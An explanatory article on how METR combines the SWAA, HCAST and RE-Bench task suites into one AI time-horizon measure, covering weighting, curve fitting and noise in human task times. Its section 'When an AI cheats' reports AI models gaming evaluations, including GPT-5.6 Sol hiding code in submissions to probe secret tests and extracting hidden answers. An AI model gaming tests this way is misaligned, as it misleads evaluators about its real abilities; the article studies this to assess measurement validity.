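# Combining different task suites into one measure of AI capability: sampling, task origin and comparability

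## What is being pooled, and why?

Researchers usually measure what an AI system can do by setting it tasks and counting the ones it completes. To compute some of the most cited figures, researchers pooled tasks that different people had written at different times and for different purposes. The best-documented of these figures is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some that are longer, so the horizon is not the longest task it can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point describes it that way.

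People now draw large conclusions from this number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say METR's chart helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same trend in a model of whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. How well the number supports such conclusions depends in good part on the tasks used to calculate it.

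### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, GSM8K is a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a system's score is the share of problems it gets right. METR uses the word "task" only for a coherent, self-contained piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

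A task suite is a set of tasks built together under shared rules for writing, timing and scoring. Closely similar tasks within a suite form a task family. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a crossword family, in which one task is to produce a 3x3 puzzle and another is to produce a 5x5 puzzle. An AI that can do one can probably do the other, so ten crossword tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The number of families is therefore as important as the number of tasks in judging the size of a pool. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks that METR now uses, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that families range in size from one task to 20.

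A pooled measure is one number computed from tasks or scores that come from several suites or benchmarks. A decathlon total is a familiar example from sport, combining results from ten events, some timed in seconds and some measured in metres.

Any test uses a few tasks as evidence about many more. The target population is all the tasks the testers want to draw a conclusion about. For a typing test at a job interview, that is the typing the job will involve. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the tasks chosen and the target population. An employer who keeps only the paragraphs that earlier applicants typed badly will underrate everyone who takes the test. Some AI benchmarks have this bias by design. Kwa and colleagues point to HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, both filtered to keep problems that the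 best language models of the time did badly on.

### Why anyone pools

A benchmark can't distinguish well between two systems that both get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. AI systems often go from the bottom of a benchmark to the top within a few years. A benchmark is saturated when new systems all score near the top, and Kwa and colleagues observe that this happens sooner and sooner. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, but a score of 40% on the new one has no fixed relation to 95% on the old one, so they can't track progress from one to the other. No ordinary benchmark gives an informative score to both GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and o1, its 2024 reasoning model.

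METR had this problem with its own tasks. The shortest ones in its main suite, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), take a person about a minute, which is already too long for the oldest systems. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), by the pseudonymous abstractapplic, repeated METR's analysis on only the HCAST tasks that had stayed private. It found no recorded success on any of them by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and a system that fails every task has no measurable time horizon. In the discussion under the post, Megan Kinniment of METR replied that METR had built a suite of very short tasks for this reason. She also described an early chart, made before that suite existed, that used only HCAST tasks and systems released within six months of each other. Extending it by twelve months gave a 95% interval for the time horizon of 30 minutes to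 two years.

Cost also favored reusing existing tasks. In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining, which means timing people as they do the tasks to get a human time for each one. The team therefore made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

Pooling gives METR a scale that begins with GPT-2, but different suites supply the evidence at different points along it. The evidence on GPT-2 and GPT-3 comes from tasks a few seconds long, while the evidence on recent systems comes mostly from tasks that are hours long, so comparing old and new systems also means comparing suites. It now also means comparing versions of the pool, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when it enlarged the pool in January 2026. This was partly because the software that lets a model use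 tools would have needed significant changes for them. METR's longest trend line combines these models' old values with values from the enlarged pool.

Pooling does not end saturation either. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### What METR's pool contains

Three suites make up the pool, and METR sometimes calls the whole of it METR-HRS, after their initials.

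SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) is the suite of very short tasks. Each of its 66 items isolates a single step of a software developer's work and takes a person from about one second to 30 seconds. The items fall into five families: choosing the right file, deciding which team should look into an alert, deciding what action a request calls for, completing one word of code, and simple arithmetic. In one item, which Kwa and colleagues list as taking three seconds, the task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from four file names.

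METR's researchers prepared 71 SWAA tasks without running any model on them, and developed the prompt on a separate set, because an author who can see how AI systems perform may unintentionally write tasks that make the trend look smoother than it is. They then dropped the tasks that more than one baseliner had failed, which left 66. Kwa later mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had written many of the SWAA tasks. The tasks were still prepared blind, since nobody had looked at results, but an AI from one of the product lines under test helped write them.

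HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. Each task consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the outcome. An AI can solve every task by editing text through a command line. The designers wanted realistic tasks that call for economically useful skills, mostly within reach of someone with a few years of professional experience, rather than tasks that were as hard as possible. In one task, rated at 56 minutes, the solver gets examples of data in two formats, infers the conversion rules and writes a script that applies them. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the full suite has 189 tasks in 78 families. The 2025 paper used 97 tasks from 46 families.

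RE-Bench differs from both. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering and was designed to compare AI systems with human machine-learning engineers. Most of the problems have no single right answer, so the solver tries to get the best score possible. In one, the solver gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the internal lists of numbers that stand for words) and has to restore as much of the model's original performance as possible. METR rates all seven problems at eight hours, so RE-Bench alone cannot show how success changes with task length. In the pool, it adds evidence at one point near the top of the scale.

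The 97, the seven and the 66 add up to 170, the size of the March 2025 pool, known as TH1. According to a footnote in the paper, the results also include six tasks that don't belong to HCAST: one from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants, and five on writing code that is robust to an adversary. These six are probably among the 97, because the total would be 176 if they were extra, and METR has kept to 170. In the discussion with abstractapplic, Kwa broke down tasks by privacy, using HCAST's categories, and his figures add up to 91, which is six fewer than 97. This is an inference from the arithmetic and is not stated in the footnote. If it is right, the group that METR labels HCAST contains six tasks from elsewhere, too few to change the result much.

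TH1.1, the January 2026 pool, has 228 tasks. METR reports that it added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks and removed 15 tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or scoring that an AI could exploit to pass. Tadepalli's counts by suite, compared with METR's figures, imply that 13 of the removed tasks came from the HCAST group and two from RE-Bench.

| Suite | Human time per task | Tasks in TH1 (March 2025) | Tasks in TH1.1 (January 2026) |
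|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | about 1 to 30 seconds | 66 (39%) | 66 (29%) |
| HCAST | about 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 (57%) | 157 (69%) |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 (4%) | 5 (2%) |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

HCAST thus supplies most of the tasks in the pool, and its share has grown. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 between the two editions.

The suites also leave a gap in task length between them. Most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, while METR aimed SWAA at tasks of two to 15 seconds, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their ability to measure horizons within the gap. The two versions of GPT-4 that METR re-estimated on TH1.1 have horizons of about three and a half minutes, which is inside the gap.

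### Pools of whole benchmarks

Unlike METR's measure, which combines individual tasks, some measures combine whole benchmarks. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses AI systems' scores on many benchmarks to estimate one general level for each system. A benchmark can be included without data on how long its tasks take people, but Nguyen and Fithian remark that this makes the result harder to interpret. Like a decathlon total, an index value can be used to rank competitors but has no unit such as seconds or metres.

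Anyone building either kind of pool has to ask whether its parts share a unit. Human time is the apparent common unit for METR's tasks, but it was not obtained the same way for all of them. METR timed its own staff on the SWAA questions with a purpose-built web app, whereas the eight hours for a RE-Bench task is the time limit the baseliners worked under. Benchmark scores lack even an apparent common unit, because 60% on one test may represent a very different achievement from 60% on another.

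Even a common unit would not guarantee a common scale of difficulty. Doubling from four seconds to eight seconds and doubling from four hours to eight hours have the same height on METR's chart. Whether they are equally large steps for an AI is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a suite of multiple-choice questions and a suite of programming jobs.

Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon over tasks that a researcher draws from some distribution, but METR's tasks were not chosen that way. People wrote them to measure the weakest systems, to resemble useful software work, or to compare AI systems with research engineers. METR said in January 2026 that it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

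METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original measurement's restriction to software engineering and research as an important limitation. Even within that field, the pooled tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. A reader may well take a two-hour horizon to mean two hours of an engineer's ordinary working day, on a codebase the engineer already knows and with colleagues to ask. More runs on the same 228 tasks would narrow the error bars around the two-hour estimate, but they could not show whether that interpretation is right.

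## How do unlike tasks become one time horizon?

METR runs an AI several times on every task in the pool and marks each run as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve that uses a task's human time to predict the AI's chance of passing it. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A three-second question about file names and an eight-hour research problem both enter the calculation as a human time and a share of runs passed.

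### From runs to passes

For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on each task. METR now lists six runs on its page of current estimates. In each run, the AI works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with the scaffold, so the team entered a score of zero for it on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They thought this was fair because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on the same tasks.

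Eight runs at one task provide much less information than runs at eight tasks, because an AI often passes a given task every time or fails it every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore reflects differences between tasks as well as luck from run to run. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AIs. When they grouped the runs by AI and task, every run had the same result in 83% of the groups. Based on the fitted curves, that figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent.

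The rule for passing differs between suites. A SWAA answer is either right or wrong. An HCAST task's scoring program returns a number from 0 to 1. Many of these tasks return only 0 or 1, and for the rest METR sets the passing threshold at the target score that baseliners also had to reach. RE-Bench baseliners had no target score, so METR uses the mean score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours.

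Passing an HCAST task means reaching a preset level, while passing a RE-Bench task means matching the average score of professionals who spent a working day on it. Unless those professionals all scored the same, some of them fell short of it too. They could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised their scores.

A pass-or-fail rule also gives no credit for partial success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed only 4% of its RE-Bench runs, and a run that nearly reached the threshold counted the same as one that achieved nothing. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, the model's 50% horizon was nearly two hours, compared with 56 minutes under the pass-or-fail rule in METR's January 2026 comparison of the two pools. Kwa and colleagues think raw scores make better use of the RE-Bench results but overstate the horizons of recent AIs,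 because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 0.5 than to match human performance half the time.

### The curve

The formula for an AI's chance of passing a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time and p is the predicted chance of a pass. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100%, and large negative numbers become nearly 0%. The AI's 50% horizon is h, because the expression in brackets is zero when t equals h. The AI's slope, β, determines how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

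Take an AI with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Each doubling of human time cuts its odds of success by about 45%, so the curve predicts a success rate of 50% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the human time at which p equals 0.8. Solving the formula for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is 60 × 0.2, or about 12 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the predicted success rate falls to 20% at five hours, which is five times the 50% horizon.

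METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% horizon in this example is not a separate measurement on 12-minute tasks. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the curve's slope. With a slope of 0.6, the AI's 50% horizon would still be one hour, but its 80% horizon would be only about six minutes. In the 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

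The formula uses human time as the only measure of a task's difficulty. Two tasks that take people equally long get the same predicted success rate, whichever suites they come from. The data don't always fit this well. Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested passed 95% of its SWAA runs and 1% of its HCAST runs. Its success rate must cross 50% somewhere in the gap between the two suites, so its estimated time horizon depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

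The formula also assumes that the chance of success falls towards zero on tasks that are far too hard. But some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions that an AI can get right 25% of the time by guessing. According to Kwa and colleagues, this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 passed 40% of its SWAA runs.

### How much each suite counts

METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, because tasks in the same family provide overlapping evidence. Larger families still count for more, but less than in proportion to their size. For example, a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of four, only twice that of a family of four tasks.

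With these weights, METR chooses the h and β that make the AI's actual results most probable. In mathematical terms, it maximizes the sum, over all tasks, of

w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that the AI passed, and p is the share that the curve predicts. METR does this for each AI separately, so a new AI on the chart does not change the horizons of the others.

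The number of families in each suite gives a rough idea of how much the suite counts. If a suite has n tasks in k families of equal size, its total weight is √(n × k). The table applies this formula to the March 2025 pool and treats each RE-Bench problem as its own family.

| Suite | Tasks | Families | Approximate total weight | Share of tasks | Approximate share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
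| SWAA | 66 | 5 | √(66 × 5) ≈ 18 | 39% | 20% |
| HCAST | 97 | 46 | √(97 × 46) ≈ 67 | 57% | 73% |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4% | 8% |

The weighting roughly halves SWAA's share and nearly doubles RE-Bench's. These figures are approximate because they assume families of equal size, while real families differ. Unequal families have a lower total weight, so the true totals for SWAA and HCAST are probably lower and the shares somewhat different. On the same assumptions, SWAA has about 14% of the weight in the January 2026 pool and HCAST about 82%.

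### The interval around a horizon

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval, calculated with a hierarchical bootstrap. This method builds many artificial task pools from the real one and measures how much the horizon varies between them. To make each pool, it draws task families at random from the real families, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. For each pool, it recalculates the weights and fits the curve again to get its horizon. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 pools, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

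In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On the older, smaller pool of tasks, the estimate was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The added long tasks narrowed the interval by about half, but its upper end was still more than twice the estimate.

The errors in different AIs' horizons are related because the AIs attempt largely the same tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for an AI, so if a pool happens to contain the easier ones, every AI's horizon comes out too long. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. For the same reason, two AIs with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly on the tasks they both attempted. The bootstrap treats each human time as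 exact and resamples only tasks already in the pool.

### How short tasks change long horizons

An AI's results on tasks of a few minutes can change its estimated horizon by hours, because one curve has to fit all the tasks and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong.

Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on some very easy tasks, but the AI passes only 90% of its runs on them. Before weighting, each of these tasks then subtracts about 0.69 from the sum that METR maximizes, as much as a task at the AI's horizon, where the curve predicts a 50% success rate. If the curve predicted 90% on the easy tasks instead, each would subtract only about 0.33. But the curve has only two parameters, so to predict 90% on the easy tasks without lowering h, it has to become shallower along its whole length.

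For a strong AI, a shallower curve usually means a longer 50% horizon. If the results in the middle of the pool fix an AI's success rate at 80% on two-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 1 reaches 50% at eight hours, while one with a slope of 0.75 reaches it at nearly 13 hours. The slope alone accounts for the difference, since the AI has done no better on any long task.

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to a little over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Strictly better results therefore lowered the headline 50% horizon by a quarter, which is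 awkward for a measure of capability.

Opus 4.6 was the only AI whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. Barry thinks this is because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the pool. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence at the long end to constrain the curve.

The tasks that Barry altered include all of SWAA and the shorter part of HCAST. In a separate check, METR found that dropping SWAA changed the horizons by less than 10%, as did removing the family weights. Short HCAST tasks therefore probably account for most of the effect on Opus 4.6. However, the formula treats all suites the same, so an unexpected failure on a SWAA task would flatten the curve in the same way and could change an estimate in a range of task lengths that only HCAST and RE-Bench cover.

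Longer tasks can also distort the curve at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post by the pseudonymous shash42, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 0% on tasks of two to four hours in the original pool. The fitted curve ran well below the model's observed success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours, the range that contains its horizon. According to the post, the two-to-four-hour range had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. The post's author suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in this field. If so, a weakness in one subject may have lowered a figure that people read as a measure of general software ability.

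### Other curves and a corrected error

Since the slope matters so much, Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some reduce the effect of failures on easy tasks. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and another uses a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. Others minimize squared errors, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Four methods assume no particular formula, and the simplest takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

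METR reports that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. For recent AIs, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results were still inside the published intervals, but that is as much because the intervals are wide as because the choice of curve matters little. The consistent direction of the changes is more informative, because it suggests that the standard method makes the curves of the strongest AIs too shallow.

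One alternative gives every AI the same slope, so only h differs between them. To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. According to Barry, the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each AI outweighs the benefit.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with their own test, leaving out about a fifth of the families at a time. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, and they used it as the baseline for their more flexible spline and item-response models. The exception was a direct score of the 50% horizon estimates, with every task counted equally. When they gave less weight to tasks from large families, the shared slope did better on that score too.

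When all AIs share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI, so a chart of 80% horizons would add no information to a chart of 50% horizons. Adding a new AI can also change the shared slope, and with it every other AI's horizon.

An error that METR corrected on March 3, 2026 also affected the slope. METR's software had been using regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values that statisticians often add to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it made every curve somewhat too shallow. As in the earlier example, this raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs. It also tended to lower those of weak AIs and generally lowered 80% horizons.

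METR's correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and changed those of earlier AIs less. An error that raises the estimates for strong AIs and lowers those for weak AIs makes progress look faster than it was. The January 2026 horizons, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

### When an AI cheats

Every method of fitting the curve uses the same list of passes and fails, so a questionable entry affects all of them. The most difficult entries to score are runs in which the AI cheated. METR looks for these with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

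One RE-Bench problem forbids certain programming functions. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that AIs sometimes cheated by using these functions indirectly, which the scoring program could not detect. They found that this had no meaningful effect on their results.

By June 2026, cheating could determine the result, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) showed. METR detected more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any other public model it had tested on the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task does not allow, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

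METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from five to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave a horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The highest estimate is over 20 times the lowest, whereas the choice of curve changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

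One reasonable argument for the standard rule is that an AI that steals the answer has not done the task. But the AI might have succeeded if it had worked honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting the runs as successes rewards the AI for finding a weakness in the test. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for an AI at this level.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. It also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of each task's instructions.

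## Do human times from different suites mean the same thing?

METR gives every task in its pool a human time, but it got those times in four ways: timing its own staff, timing contractors, adopting a fixed time limit, and having researchers make estimates. The method depends largely on how long the task is, so an error in one method affects tasks of some lengths more than others.

### Four ways to get a human time

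METR's staff answered the SWAA questions. METR's setup for longer tasks adds seconds or tens of seconds to the measured time, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore used a web app whose timer started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer. They collected four timings for each multiple-choice question and allowed only one answer, to prevent repeated guessing. They collected three timings for each fill-in question and let people keep trying until they were right or chose to skip it.

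Contractors did the HCAST tasks in the same computer environment as the AIs, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. Their times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

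RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours long because that was the baseliners' time limit, so a problem's difficulty affects only the score an AI has to match. With a four-hour limit, the same problems could have entered the pool as four-hour tasks with a lower passing score.

When METR has no successful timed attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the human time, sometimes after consulting an expert. The researcher can draw on informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. The 2025 paper used estimates for 21 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times in TH1.1 at 29%, or about 66 tasks.

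Estimated human times are most common among the longest tasks. In TH1, METR had measured times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In TH1.1, it had them for five of 31, so the other 26 rely on estimates. The pool contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks. The matching counts suggest but do not prove that these are the five with measured times. If so, METR has no measured time for any HCAST task of eight hours or more.

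### Opposite errors at the two ends

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or understanding how to submit. A ten-minute HCAST task may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is meant to test, yet an AI that passes it gets credit for a ten-minute task. Longer tasks are less affected, since five minutes of reading is half of a ten-minute task but about 1% of an eight-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly tracks difficulty for AIs on tasks of about two to 30 minutes, and this overhead may be part of the reason.

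Counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter. Suppose one person finishes a task in six hours and two others give up after eight. METR would record six hours, although the two failures suggest that the task usually takes longer. Survival analysis would treat each failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), notes that using this method would increase the human times.

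METR left out failed attempts because some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, or seemed to get bored or interrupted, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task is for an AI. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But on the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so METR discarded most of them. Kwa and colleagues think the human times for these tasks may be too short, in which case METR is understating both the horizons of strong AIs and how fast AIs are improving.

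The failures matter a great deal when AIs are compared directly with the baseliners. Although METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task, their own 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues, who calculated it, consider this figure artificially low because of the incentives. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, uses an alternative horizon based on where an AI's results intersect with those of people. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. Because assumptions about human performance can change the result from hundreds of billions of minutes to about half an hour, this measure needs much better human data than METR has.

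According to Kwa, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen human times by about 25%, and different conventions of this kind could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR also revises individual human times as it learns more, and changed them for about one in six of the tasks it carried over from TH1 to TH1.1.

### How noisy the times are

In the March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry of METR estimated how far human times differ from the "true" length of a task. Barry used tasks with several successful baselines to measure how much people vary, and tasks that were estimated first and successfully baselined later to measure how good the estimates are. Barry concluded that 80% of single baselines are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. So a task estimated at eight hours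 could easily take a typical baseliner three hours or 20.

Averaging several baselines reduces the error, but a single estimate leaves nothing to average. On Barry's model of the noise, the average of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. The factor of four may also be optimistic for the tasks that depend on estimates. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that someone had later finished under timed conditions, and METR often uses an estimate because nobody has finished the task that way.

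With noise this large, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates as a group, because they include some tasks that really are long and some whose errors happened to be upward. An AI that passes a task listed at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours even if a person would need only eight. The success-only rule has the opposite effect, making long tasks look too short, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

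The simpler of Barry's two ways of measuring the effect was to cap every human time at eight hours. Barry chose that limit because several of the tasks probably do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent AIs fell by 10% to 15%, and older AIs changed less. Because some horizons still exceeded eight hours, Barry inferred that gross overestimates of long tasks did not account for the results. This is only partly reassuring, because the capped pool has no task longer than eight hours, so any horizon above that comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

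The other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the noise in the human times can't be removed, Barry added more to see how it affected the results. At each level of added noise, Barry made 200 altered copies of the data and refitted the curve to each. More noise generally meant a longer 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Barry then extended this trend back to zero noise to estimate the horizon without it.

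The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With one slope for all AIs, the correction was only 6%, but the corrected horizon was nearly the same, at 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement is some evidence for a horizon below eight hours, but the method relies on extrapolation and its results are imprecise. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. METR concludes that noise may be inflating the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs by enough to justify a cut of about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible.

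For AIs before Claude Opus 4.5, the SIMEX correction to the 50% horizon was small. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' 2025 finding that multiplying every human time by a random factor hardly changed their forecasts. Noise in the times of the longest tasks became important only when AIs started passing those tasks.

Like METR, *Think Fast* relies on some estimated times. For benchmarks without human times, it used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate them, giving the model up to 50 similar problems with known times. On benchmarks with real times, the best version of this method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. If the errors in METR's estimates follow the distribution that Barry assumed, those estimates would be off by a factor of about 2.3 on the same measure. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that an AI estimates better than METR's researchers. But *Think Fast* carries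 the uncertainty in its times through to the final results, whereas METR's published intervals are calculated as if every human time were exact.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes depends on who does it, but all of this assumes that each task has one true length. Kwa and colleagues measured this dependence in a small experiment, comparing how long maintainers and outside contractors took on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Maintainers then graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's proposed change. A score of 1 meant that they could accept the solution as it was, and 0.25 meant that it needed minor changes first.

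One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks, and contractors attempted four of them.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

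Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking five to 18 times longer. The ratios vary by more than a factor of three, but the extra time was always between 64 and 93 minutes. With only four tasks this could be chance, but unfamiliarity with the code seems to have added about an hour to each contractor's time, however small the job was. An added hour would matter far less on a task that takes a maintainer all day.

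The contractors' times predicted the AIs' performance better than the maintainers' times did. Issue 11 involved writing simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in about 30 runs. That result would be strange for a five-minute task but is ordinary for one that takes an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of someone who knows it well.

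*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that newcomers are therefore the wrong comparison. Most software developers know the code they work on, so a forecast of when AI could take over their work should compare it with people who have that knowledge. METR responded to the problem by choosing tasks that need little background, but the paper objects that this removes an advantage people have in real jobs. This is a good reason not to treat a two-hour horizon as two hours of an employee's time. The contractors' times can still be a valid measure of how long newcomers need, and the gap between newcomers and people with the relevant background is probably smaller on HCAST tasks, which need much less background than these issues did.

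### When annotators guess the times

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django. For its human times, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They sorted the tasks into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues converted each range into a single number, which was 3.9 minutes for the shortest range.

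With these times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own task pool for AIs from 2024. Estimates from the two sets of tasks differ most for the weaker AIs.

| AI | 50% horizon, METR's tasks | 50% horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
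| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

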